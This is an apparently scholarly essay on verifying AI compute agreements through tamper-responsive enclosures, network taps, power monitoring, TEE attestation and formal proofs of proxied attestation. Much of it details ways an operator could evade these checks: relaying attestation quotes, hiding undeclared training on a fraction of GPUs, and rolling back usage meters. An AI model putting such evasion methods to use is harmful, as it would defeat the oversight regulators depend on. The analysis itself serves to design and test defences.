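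AI chips are awkward to enclose because they get so hot. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that removes the heat has to pass through the enclosure's wall or exchange heat at it. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but a rack has more parts that can fail, and opening the enclosure for a repair defeats its purpose. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a rack can keep working after a few failures.

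If each of 10,000 enclosures had one false alarm every ten years, the operator would get almost three a day. That would be tolerable if an alarm only called an engineer, but not if it destroyed the GPU.

The best enclosures on the market protect small cryptographic processors. As of April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They can't say how much each additional device would cost an attacker, which determines whether an attack on one machine could be repeated on a thousand.

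### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose. The common kind measures memory cells inside a chip. It can identify the chip, but O'Gara and colleagues note that it doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering.

An enclosure PUF (physically unclonable function) derives a key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's walls, which a circuit measures when the machine starts. The machine needs this key to decrypt its firmware or to sign attestation reports. If somebody drills through a wall while the power is off, the measurements change and the machine can't derive the key. While the machine is running, the same circuit can erase the key if it detects an intrusion.

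The regulator can check this seal remotely. The engineer closes the box and records the public half of its signing key, and a later signature with that key is evidence that the box is still intact. The seal also needs no battery to protect a machine that is switched off.

Petrie and Aarne describe several weaknesses. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. The key must also pass through wires and registers, where a fine probe might read it. If the key protects only firmware that every machine shares, a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware, and the operator could then run machines after breaking their enclosures.

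### The flexHEG enclosure

FlexHEG puts an accelerator in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which checks how the accelerator is used. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, the guarantee processor is part of an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. It can record this traffic, count operations or block work that breaks a rule. It also controls the keys for encrypted links to other accelerators, so it can identify which ones are connected.

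The interlock would also reveal the second CVM that a quote leaves out, because that CVM's data would have to pass through the interlock too. The regulator doesn't have to trust the GPU's internal security, because the interlock treats the GPU as a black box.

The regulator has to trust the guarantee processor instead. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open source so that outsiders can look for backdoors, but the outsiders would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design. Harack and colleagues think this is more manageable for hardware outside the AI chip, because that hardware doesn't need the latest manufacturing technology. Rival states could make it together in an older type of factory.

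A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past work if inspectors can visit. Enforcing a promise about future work requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone tampers with it, since a broken seal won't deter an operator who openly abandons the agreement.

Petrie and Aarne hoped flexHEG would be deployed at large scale by 2027. However, they estimate that new accelerators with flexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Replacing an existing part, such as the network card, would be faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still lists flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development.

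### Watching power from outside

A regulator can also measure what enters and leaves a data centre. Large training runs draw high power for long periods. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations can draw power in a similar pattern, and no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use.

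Classifiers identify training more accurately when they combine power measurements with other signals. Those that also use network traffic and processor activity have reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises training as other work.

Power readings would also reveal little about a small hidden run. At 1,200 watts each, 10,000 GPUs use 12 megawatts, and 100 of them use 0.12 megawatts. If the operator switched those 100 from declared inference to undeclared training, the building's total might hardly change. An inspector can use power readings to put an upper bound on how many chips are running, but the readings are much weaker evidence of what the chips are doing.

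### A design without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya proposes a system for rival states that will never trust each other's chips. It records network traffic and later checks random samples of it. For inference, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Enclosure: the operator groups a few hundred accelerators into a pod and routes all its outside traffic through a network tap.
2. Commitment: the tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data.
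3. Challenge: the verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated computer room inside its own data centre.
4. Re-computation: three small computer clusters run the same work again and compare results. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
5. Release: if the clusters agree, the verifier receives a short verdict and nothing else.

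The operator may suspect that the verifier's tap is leaking the operator's data, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator recomputes the hashes to check them. The operator's own equipment then converts the light signal to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. A second splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that this equipment passed on the right hashes.

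Physical inspection suits this design well. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together. An engineer can examine it under a microscope and doesn't have to certify a GPU with billions of transistors. Cankaya treats any chip that the relying party didn't make as untrusted, even after inspection.

Re-computation may not reproduce the original result exactly, because the same AI model can give slightly different results when additions happen in a different order. The operator therefore has to record the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. An untrusted GPU can do the heavy calculation if a small trusted device gives it the inputs, withholds the operator's claimed result, and then compares that result with the GPU's.

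The system also depends on cameras, sensors or people to watch the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, because the operator could otherwise move data around the tap. Cankaya would accept a small leak and aims to keep hidden radio and power-line channels below kilobits per second. Copying out a 10-gigabyte model at one kilobit per second would take about two and a half years, while someone could carry it out on a disk in an afternoon.

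The aim is to deter cheating, so the system doesn't have to stop every attempt. As with a cloud provider's reputation, the risk of exposure has to outweigh the gain. This assumes that exposure is unambiguous, but a software bug or memory error can also cause a hash mismatch, and a cheater could blame one of these. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate them.

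The design is a proposal, and Cankaya lists many gaps. Nobody has built the fixed-function network filter it calls for, and nobody knows how much of a real data centre's outgoing traffic the verifier could reproduce. Training is harder to cover than inference, because it needs either a perimeter around a much larger cluster or taps on much faster internal links. Taps can't reveal anything about a data centre the verifier doesn't know exists.

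### How much computation could go unseen

The operator may be able to use part of the fleet for something else even if every quote is true and every GPU is in its place. This is because attestation of one CVM doesn't cover its neighbour, and an engineer looking at a GPU can't see which CVM is using it.

A short calculation checks Gloria Z's estimate, mentioned earlier, that 1% of 10,000 GPUs could reach the draft treaty's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days. If N is the number of GPUs, f the hidden fraction, r the operations each performs per second and C the threshold, the time needed is

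t = C / (N × f × r)

With her figures, t = 10<sup>24</sup> / (10,000 × 0.01 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days. Her rough estimate is a little low but reasonable.

The estimate also assumes that the GPUs always run at their full rate, which training seldom achieves. The last column below uses 40% of the full rate as an example.

| Hidden share | GPUs | Days at full rate | Days at 40% of full rate |
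|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,157 | 2,894 |
| 1% | 100 | 116 | 289 |
| 5% | 500 | 23 | 58 |

To keep a hidden run at the full rate below the threshold for a year, the regulator would have to account for all but about 32 GPUs, or 0.3% of the fleet. The operator doesn't have to set particular GPUs aside. In raw computing time, 1% of the fleet equals 14 minutes a day on every GPU, although switching between jobs would use up some of that.

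Counting GPUs prevents the operator from adding undeclared ones but doesn't limit what the declared ones do. One way to limit this is to compare the work the operator declares with the work the hardware could have done. The comparison would have to be accurate to within a fraction of a percent, even though an honest operator also has idle time and failed jobs. The chips' performance counters could help, but Gloria Z notes that they can also leak secrets from CVMs.

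Another method is a memory challenge. The verifier fills all the free memory in a machine with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces under a strict time limit. An operator that has kept some of the memory for another model has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own main memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. A probe close to the server should be able to detect that difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this.

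Filling a pod's main and GPU memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The operator would have to interrupt its service each time, so the verifier couldn't do this constantly, and a challenge at noon provides little evidence of what ran at midnight. Gloria Z lists complete accounting among the problems without a settled design.

### Private inference and treaty verification

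Companies already use TEEs to sell private AI inference. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller company Tinfoil have published designs in which the user's app checks an attestation report before it sends a prompt. A treaty inspector could use much of the same technology, but needs to learn something different from it.

| | Customer of private inference | State verifying a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to know | whether anyone else can read the prompt | whether any machine breaks the agreed rules |
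| Machines that matter | those that handle the prompt | every machine, declared or not |
| Likely adversary | a careless provider or a rogue employee | a state that may control the operator and the chip maker |
| Effect of a second, unattested CVM | none, if the app refuses to connect to it | a possible violation |

The customer's prompt stays private even if 1% of the provider's GPUs are secretly training another model, so the customer can ignore what the other machines do. The state has to establish that no GPUs are secretly training models, and a secure connection to one trustworthy confidential virtual machine (CVM) doesn't help it do that.

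Gloria Z nevertheless makes a good case for using TEEs in governance. Companies already have a commercial reason to build attestation, publish their code and repair flaws, so a treaty body wouldn't have to persuade them to start from nothing. TEEs could also make some surveillance unnecessary, because the attested software could pass every request through a safety filter and log how much computation it used without letting anyone read the conversation.

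Zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic alternative, need no trusted hardware but are far slower. They can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). Confidential mode usually slows computation by a few percent.

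The case against TEEs starts with the vendor's control of the keys and the operator's physical access. Commercial demand may not fix these problems, because a company gains little from protecting an ordinary customer against a state. Gloria Z adds that companies may neglect updates and revocation once their product is good enough to sell.

Gloria Z and Cankaya disagree about whether rival states could ever trust the same chip. Gloria Z is cautiously optimistic because projects such as OpenTitan publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products already use them. Cankaya thinks researchers should give such chips very low priority. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, so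 Cankaya's argument seems stronger for GPUs than for a small security chip that both states could watch being made.

Harack and colleagues suggest using TEEs and network taps together. Each would produce commitments to the work a machine did, so an operator who wanted to cheat would have to make two separate systems produce the same false account. Confidential computing could start sooner because some AI chips already support it. With either approach, however, the states would have to inspect the hardware together and then monitor it continuously.

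## When proxied attestation is equivalent to physical attestation

The regulator can learn about the server in slot 7 from an engineer who has inspected it, or from a signed quote sent through the operator's network and perhaps a verification service. The quote costs far less, but whether it can be formally equivalent to the engineer's evidence depends on how equivalence is defined.

### Possible meanings of "equivalent"

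A relay attack would meet the loosest definition of equivalence, which requires only that two kinds of evidence pass the same checks. Machine B passed every check on slot 7 by forwarding A's answers.

Another possibility is unforgeability. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018), a design for running a company's secret AI model on its customer's computer, describes unforgeability as a game. The adversary loads programs of its choice onto genuine hardware and collects as many quotes as it likes, while a referee lists everything the hardware signs. The adversary wins by producing a valid quote whose contents aren't on the list. A relayed quote is always on the list, because A signed it. B can therefore deceive the regulator with a relayed quote even if the hardware's quotes are unforgeable in this sense.

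A researcher could also write down the desired properties and search for attacks on each, as Sardar and colleagues did for attested TLS. This method covers only the properties the researcher thought to include.

Universal composability (UC) emulation is more demanding. It compares the real system with an ideal trusted service in every respect an outsider could observe, whatever else runs alongside the system. The rest of this section uses this definition.

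### A courier and a signature

Suppose Alice sends payment orders to Bob. In the ideal world, she gives each order to a trusted courier, who hands it to Bob exactly once and tells him that it came from Alice. An adversary can read and delay the order but can't change it. In the real world, Alice signs each order and sends it over a network that the adversary controls, and Bob accepts anything with her valid signature.

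An outside observer, called the environment, chooses Alice's orders, sees what Bob receives and talks to the adversary throughout. At the end it guesses which world it is in. The ideal world contains no signatures, so a program called the simulator creates its own key pair, signs each order, and shows the result to the environment as if it had come off the network. If the environment's guess is no better than chance, Bob is as safe with the signatures as with the courier.

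In this example, the environment can tell the real and ideal worlds apart by having Alice order one payment of €100 and telling the adversary to deliver the signed order twice. Bob receives two orders in the real world, but in the ideal world the courier delivers only one, and no simulator can make him deliver another. If Alice numbers her orders and Bob refuses repeats, the environment would have to forge Alice's signature to tell the worlds apart.

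In symbols, a protocol π UC-emulates an ideal service φ if for every adversary A there is a simulator S such that, for every environment Z,

EXEC(π, A, Z) ≈ EXEC(φ, S, Z)

EXEC is the environment's final guess. The sign ≈ means that the probability of the environment guessing "real" differs negligibly between the two sides. All the programs must finish in a reasonable time, because an environment with unlimited time could break the signatures.

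Emulation means that the real protocol is at least as secure as the ideal service. Full equivalence would also require the reverse, but a regulator who wants to replace an engineer's evidence needs only emulation. The regulator could then design its licensing rules as if it had the ideal service and, under some technical conditions, the rules would stay secure when the real protocol was used instead.

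The definition does not specify which ideal service to use, so a proof of emulation is only as useful to the regulator as the service chosen.

### The attested-execution model

Most UC proofs about TEEs start from an ideal service that Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (2017), called G<sub>att</sub>. It represents all the TEE processors in the world at once. It has a single pair of signing keys, of which everybody knows the public one, and a registry of the parties who own a processor. An owner can make two calls:

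- install(idx, prog) creates an enclave, an isolated space for the program prog in the protocol session idx. G<sub>att</sub> gives it empty memory and returns a random identifier, eid.
- resume(eid, inp) runs the program on the input inp and the enclave's current memory. G<sub>att</sub> saves the new memory and returns the output, outp, with a signature.

The signature covers four items:

σ = Sign(msk, (idx, eid, prog, outp))

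Here msk is the secret signing key. The input isn't one of the four signed values, so a program has to repeat the regulator's nonce in its output to show that it received the nonce.

The host (the processor's owner) chooses which programs to install, what inputs they get, when to resume them and whether to forward their outputs. It can also install as many enclaves as it likes. But it can't read or change an enclave's memory, or return it to an earlier state, and it can't obtain a signature on anything the program didn't output.

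Pass and colleagues don't claim that any existing processor provably behaves like this. They leave each manufacturer to specify which attackers its processor resists, and their theorems assume the adversary stays within those limits. A theorem based on G<sub>att</sub> therefore doesn't apply to a TDX server with an interposer under its memory.

In one of Pass and colleagues' proofs, two parties who each own a processor want to compute something together from their secret inputs. The simulator imitates the honest party by running that party's enclave on the adversary's own processor. The environment can't detect this because the signature doesn't identify a particular processor. The proof needs this anonymity, but the same anonymity would help B pass off A's answers as its own.

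They modelled anonymous signatures because SGX offered them at the time. Today's TDX quotes are closer to a variant they also discuss, because a verifier can trace a quote to a particular machine's certificate. But the certificate doesn't show where that machine is.

Pass and colleagues also found that a TEE can't always replace a trusted third party. Suppose the regulator has a secret list of banned models, the operator has a secret log, and they want to compare the two without revealing either. If only the operator has a TEE, no protocol can make general computations of this kind UC-secure without some further trusted setup. Part of the trouble is that every protocol shares the same signing key, so a signature made for one purpose remains valid evidence elsewhere. They show that a single processor is enough if there is also one global set of public parameters. Their impossibility result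 concerns joint computation on secrets, so it doesn't rule out remote attestation.

### AGATE and rollback

G<sub>att</sub> assumes a better TEE than anyone can buy. *AGATE* (Martinico and Kohlweiss, 2025) replaces G<sub>att</sub> with a model that a protocol designer can adjust. The designer specifies the features that programs in the TEE can use (such as a trusted clock), the attacks that the host can carry out, and what each signature covers. The model reduces to G<sub>att</sub> when the features are ordinary computation and the ability to verify other attestations, the host can carry out no attacks, and each signature covers the four items above.

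A designer can include rollback among the attacks in the model. After each resume call, the model keeps a copy of the enclave and gives the adversary a pointer to it. The Fork attack runs an old copy while leaving the current enclave in place, and the Rollback attack replaces the current enclave with an old copy.

Suppose the stored copies of the regulator's usage meter record 0, 80 and 160 hours. With Fork, the operator can start a second meter from the 0-hour copy and run it beside the official one, which records 160. With Rollback, the operator can return the official meter to 0. The difference matters if the operator later loses control of the server, because an honest successor would continue from 160 hours after a Fork but from 0 after a Rollback.

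Martinico and Kohlweiss also sketch a defence that gives the TEE a small trusted store the host can't rewind. The store only has to hold a hash. After every call, a wrapper around the program saves a hash of the enclave's state there, and before the next call it checks the current state against the saved hash and stops if they don't match. In the proof, the simulator turns each attempted rollback into an abort, so the wrapped TEE emulates one that the operator can crash but not rewind.

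Their general claims about strengthening a weak TEE with a wrapper are conjectures. They offer the proofs as templates that a designer has to adapt to each feature or attack.

The model also leaves out stolen signing keys. A party verifies a signature by asking the ideal service, which looks in a table to see whether it produced that signature. An operator with an extracted key therefore gains nothing inside the model, although the TEE.fail researchers could sign any report they liked with such a key. The attestation signing key stays safe even in the "transparent enclave" version of the model, where the adversary can learn everything in an enclave's memory.

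### An ideal device that somebody has checked

None of these models describes the server that the regulator's engineer inspected. An ideal version of that server, called F here, has to deliver all seven of the claims a verifier needs. It could work like this:

1. Setup: the engineer names one device d, its place and the approved program p. The memory of d starts empty.
2. Work: the operator sends d an input, and d runs p on the input and its current memory, saves the new memory and returns the output. It runs nothing else.
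3. Check: the regulator sends a nonce. If d is in its place and running p, F replies with the names of the device, place and program, the nonce, and a hash of the current memory. Otherwise F doesn't reply.
4. Interference: the operator can move d, switch it off, and delay or block any message. It can't answer for d, read or change its memory, or return the memory to an earlier state.

Here, proxied attestation counts as equivalent to physical attestation if it UC-emulates F. An inspected server only approximates F, because the engineer can't see inside the chips and someone may open the chassis after the inspection.

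| Claim | F | G<sub>att</sub> | AGATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device is genuine | yes | yes, it is some registered processor | same as G<sub>att</sub> |
| The code is the stated code | yes | yes | yes, if the signature covers the program |
| The evidence is fresh | yes | yes, if the program returns the nonce | same as G<sub>att</sub> |
| It is the same device as before | yes | yes, while the same enclave exists | yes, if the signature covers the machine's identity |
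| It stands in the stated custody | yes | no | no, unless the designer adds a location feature |
| Its stored state has not been rewound | yes | yes, by assumption | yes, if the designer leaves out Rollback and Fork |
| Nothing else runs on it | yes | no | no |

G<sub>att</sub> partly supports the claim that the regulator is reaching the same processor in June as in January, because the owner of one processor can't resume an enclave that another owner installed. If June's signature contains January's eid, the same owner's processor produced both signatures. But if B was already forwarding messages to A in January, the regulator has only confirmed that it is still talking to A.

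The last claim fails in both models because an owner can install any number of enclaves, and no enclave's signature mentions the others.

### Two worlds with the same transcript

The slot 7 exchange is an example of a general argument with two premises. The message premise is that the regulator's only evidence is messages that arrive over the network. The access premise is that the operator can get a genuine device's answer to any message, either by forwarding the message to the device or by computing the answer with the device's stolen key.

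Suppose that in the honest world A is in slot 7, and in the relay world B is there and gets its answers from A. The regulator chooses its nonces in the same way in both worlds, and A computes its answers in the same way, so each possible transcript is equally likely in both. The regulator's verdict depends only on the transcript. Therefore

P(accept in the relay world) = P(accept in the honest world)

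A test that accepts honest servers 99% of the time also accepts relayed ones 99% of the time. Adding rounds of questions, stronger cryptography or more certificates doesn't help, because B can forward those messages too.

Arrival times may make the transcripts slightly different. Let δ be the largest difference between the two worlds in the chance of any one event, such as "the answer took more than 213 ms". Then

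P(accept in the relay world) ≥ P(accept in the honest world) − δ

If δ is 0.02, a test that accepts 99% of honest servers still accepts at least 97% of relayed ones. The difference could add up over many checks. But the operator can delay A's honest answers by two milliseconds from the first day, so that the timing doesn't change when the relay begins.

Relaying rules out UC emulation of F. Suppose the environment has the adversary put B in slot 7 and forward everything to A. In the real world, the regulator accepts 99% of the time. In the ideal world, F doesn't reply because the approved device isn't running in slot 7, and no simulator can make it reply. The environment can therefore distinguish the two worlds almost every time.

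The argument applies to any fact that makes no difference to the answers. If A really is in slot 7 but a second CVM beside it trains another model, the approved CVM on A gives the same answers, so the regulator can't learn about the second CVM from them. The argument doesn't extend to A's code, because loading a different program would change A's measurements and leave B with nothing acceptable to forward. But an operator who holds A's key can forge the measurements too, so the regulator can't rely on the code claim either in that case.

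To escape the conclusion, a remedy has to make one of the premises false.

| Remedy | Premise it denies | When the argument applies again |
|---|---|---|
| Binding the quote to the session | neither | B forwards the whole session unopened |
| List of approved processors | access, for unlisted machines | A is on the list, or the operator has a listed machine's key |
| Response-time limit | messages, because a clock measures distance | a nearby machine has a copy of the key |
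| Wired port used by an engineer | messages, during the visit | the engineer has left |
| Provider's endorsement | access, for machines outside the provider's fleet | A and B both belong to the provider |
| Inspected and guarded chip | access from anywhere except slot 7 | someone removes the chip or copies its key |

Unlike with the other remedies, a relay to the guarded chip does no harm. The operator can still query the chip, but it is in slot 7, so its responses describe the machine the regulator asked about.

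### DCEA's theorem

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) ties a CVM's Intel quote to a TPM certified by the cloud provider. Rezabek and colleagues use AGATE to define an ordinary TEE, G<sub>TEE</sub>, and a stronger one, G<sub>CloudTEE</sub>, which adds a feature called GetLocationProof. They state in Theorem 1 that the DCEA protocol running on G<sub>TEE</sub> UC-emulates G<sub>CloudTEE</sub> against any static adversary who controls the host.

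In the formal version of the protocol, a wrapper around the program in the CVM performs the binding described earlier. For the nonce n, it requests a vTPM quote and the vTPM's public key, AK, from the host, and then obtains a TEE quote that covers SHA384(AK ‖ n). The location proof consists of the two quotes and AK.

The proof has four steps:

1. Reduction: a result from AGATE allows a wrapped weak TEE to replace a stronger one in any larger protocol. It is then enough to show that the wrapper imitates the one missing feature, GetLocationProof.
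2. Simulator: the simulator runs its own imitation of the TPM, including the PCRs that record the host's software. It also alters signatures from the ideal world so that they appear to come from a wrapped program.
3. Proxy attack: suppose the adversary presents a vTPM quote from another machine. The simulator notices the mismatch, or the other machine fails to unseal the key because its PCRs differ. The simulator then makes the ideal service abort or return a proof that fails verification.
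4. Indistinguishability: the environment could now tell the worlds apart only by forging a hardware signature or defeating the wrapper's binding.

The theorem assumes a static adversary, which chooses the parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. It doesn't cover an operator who behaves honestly at first, studies the checks and then takes over one more server.

Rezabek and colleagues also assume that the processor and TPM work correctly, that their makers are honest, and that the provider guards the machines and doesn't tamper with them. They exclude hardware flaws unknown at deployment. Their formal definitions of both TEEs have empty attack lists, so the adversary can't roll back either one, and the theorem doesn't cover resets.

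The first step depends on unfinished work. Rezabek and colleagues cite AGATE's Theorem 6, but in the AGATE preprint Theorem 6 is about removing an attack, while DCEA adds a feature. Theorems 4 and 5 in the preprint are about adding a feature, and the numbering may differ between versions. All three theorems hold only if a conjecture does, and that conjecture has to be proved for DCEA's particular wrapper. The four steps attempt to prove it, but even the longer version in the appendix is labelled a proof sketch.

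The definition of the ideal service is also incomplete. When a program requests a location proof, G<sub>CloudTEE</sub> passes the request to G<sub>TEE</sub>, but the published definition of G<sub>TEE</sub> has no rule for answering it and no record of where any processor is. The service is presumably meant to confirm that the TEE is in the provider's cloud, but the formal definition doesn't require this.

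### Two machines with the same software

The forwarding attack on DCEA described earlier is a good test of the third step. The tenant runs the approved CVM on a workshop server, W, and forwards its TPM requests to a rented server, R, in the provider's building. Both servers started the same approved host software, so PCRs 17 and 18 contain 2ab0 and 77e1 on both. R has a vTPM key sealed to those values.

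When the regulator sends the nonce 3e7a, R's vTPM signs it. The wrapper on W hashes R's public key with 3e7a, and W's processor signs the result. Both quotes contain the nonce, both certificate chains are valid, and the hash and the software records match. The regulator wrongly concludes that the CVM is in the provider's building.

The proof rules out this attack on the grounds that a remote machine would either lack the sealed key or fail to unseal it. But R holds its own sealed key, and its registers contain the values needed to unseal it. The tenant never moved the key to W.

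Rezabek and colleagues stress that the values in PCRs 0 to 7 don't identify a machine, because machines with identical software have identical values. They identify machines by the TPM's certificate and Intel's hardware identifier instead. But the location proof doesn't tie those two identities to one chassis, so one can belong to R and the other to W. The formal model of the TPM has a similar gap. It stores each key under a handle without recording which machine created the key. Before signing, it checks only whether the requesting machine's registers satisfy the key's policy, so two machines with equal registers are interchangeable in the model.

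As suggested earlier, the attack would fail if the software on R answered only CVMs running on R, or if a provider's certificate covered R's TPM and processor together. The theorem includes neither condition, but it seems plausible if one of them is added and the ideal service is properly defined.

Even a repaired theorem would establish equivalence only to a TEE that can prove it is in the provider's cloud, not to F when the provider is hostile. Suppose the provider puts a server in an unguarded warehouse and issues a valid certificate for its TPM. The real protocol accepts the server, and so does the ideal service, because the simulator fills its list of valid TPMs with the keys that the provider has certified. The real and ideal worlds match, so the theorem remains true even though the provider is deceiving the regulator. F would not reply, because the device isn't in its stated place.

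The theorem also does not apply to a provider who installs an interposer. It assumes trusted custody, which the regulator must establish without relying on the theorem.

### Devices that the operator can reset

F also assumes that the operator can't rewind the device's memory. Before confidential computing existed, cryptographers working on tamper-proof tokens studied what happens without this assumption. In *Universally Composable Multi-party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware* (2007), Jonathan Katz considered a party who seals a program in a small device and gives it to someone they don't trust. The holder can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside. Katz showed that parties who exchange such tokens can jointly compute any function with UC security. A regulator that has its own sealed chip installed in the operator's rack is in a similar position.

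In *New Constructions for UC Secure Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware* (2008), Chandran, Goyal and Sahai allowed the holder to reset the token and found that general UC-secure computation is still possible, even if the token has no lasting memory. They also covered a party who passes on a token received from someone else without knowing what program it contains. This is a relay attack in which the party forwards hardware instead of messages.

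Resets are dangerous for a token that uses random numbers carelessly. For example, a common way to prove knowledge of a secret key x begins with the token choosing a random number r and committing to it. The verifier replies with a challenge e, and the token returns

s = r + e·x

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Here the prime is 101, x is 37 and r is 20. The operator sends the challenge 3 and gets 20 + 111 = 131, which is 30 modulo 101. It then resets the token to the moment after the commitment and sends the challenge 5. The answer is 20 + 185 = 205, or 3. Subtracting the two answers eliminates r:

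x = (30 − 3) / (3 − 5) = 37 (modulo 101)

The operator has recovered the secret key without opening the token. A token can prevent this by receiving the whole request in one message and deriving r from the secret key and that message. Even after a reset, the token then gives the same answer to the same request and uses a different r for a different request.

With this precaution, a resettable token can still sign, decrypt and check other evidence, because the right answer to these requests doesn't depend on earlier ones. But it can't enforce a limit on how many requests it answers. If a token allows q answers before it stops and the operator resets it r times, the operator gets (r + 1)·q answers. No program in the token can prevent this, because each reset returns the token to its initial state.

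Pass and colleagues give an example in which such a limit protects people's privacy. A hospital sends a program containing its patient database to a cloud server. Analysts can ask for statistics, and the program adds random noise to each answer to hide individual patients. Because averaging repeated answers reduces the noise, the program stops after a fixed number of answers. Suppose the noise in a patient count is typically about 10. The average of 100 independent answers is typically off by only 1, and the average of 10,000 by only 0.1. If the program stops after 100 answers but the server can reset it 99 times, the server can collect 10,000 answers.

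They call a program that keeps secret memory in this way a stateful obfuscation. They prove that G<sub>att</sub> can provide it, while tokens without memory can't, even combined with a perfect method of hiding a program's code. The proof for G<sub>att</sub> relies on memory that the host can't rewind. A TEE that keeps its state on the operator's disk doesn't meet that condition, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The wrapper in AGATE would restore the condition if the trusted store survives every reset.

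### When equivalence holds

The two-worlds argument fails when the verifier accepts answers from only one device and that device is guarded in the right place. This suggests conditions under which proxied attestation does emulate F. Suppose an engineer has inspected device d in slot 7 and recorded its public key, K.

1. Only d can sign with the secret half of K.
2. Somebody the regulator trusts ensures that d stays in slot 7 and that nobody opens it.
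3. The hardware isolates the approved program, and the measured software on d runs nothing else and signs only true reports about itself.
4. The memory of d can't return to an earlier state, or d stops if it does.
5. Everyone who handles the evidence either forwards the original or translates it honestly.

The proof would resemble the one for Alice's signatures. The simulator creates a key pair to stand in for K. Whenever F answers a check, the simulator signs the answer and gives it to the adversary as a quote from d. The simulator lets F's answer through if the adversary forwards the quote to the regulator, by any route, and blocks the answer if the adversary blocks the quote. The environment could tell the two worlds apart only if the regulator accepted a quote that F had never issued, which the first and third conditions prevent. If d can stop after a reset, as the fourth condition allows,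 F must allow this too.

Intermediaries who only forward messages don't affect this result, however many there are. A verification service that issues its own token adds another party who has to be honest, unless the regulator also checks the original quote.

The regulator checks quotes against K directly, so someone who stole the vendor's root key couldn't use it to certify an impostor. The vendor could still have kept a copy of the chip's secrets or built in a backdoor, and the engineer would be unlikely to detect either. On servers whose signing keys change with each security update, someone trusted must also link each new key to the same device.

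The effort the conditions require depends on the adversary. Against a software-level operator, one inspection may be enough if the machine then stays where it is, its software has no unpatched flaws, and its memory is protected against resets. Against a physical-level operator, the regulator also needs a continuous guard or a tamper-responsive enclosure. Against a vendor-level adversary, no inspection can fully confirm the third condition.
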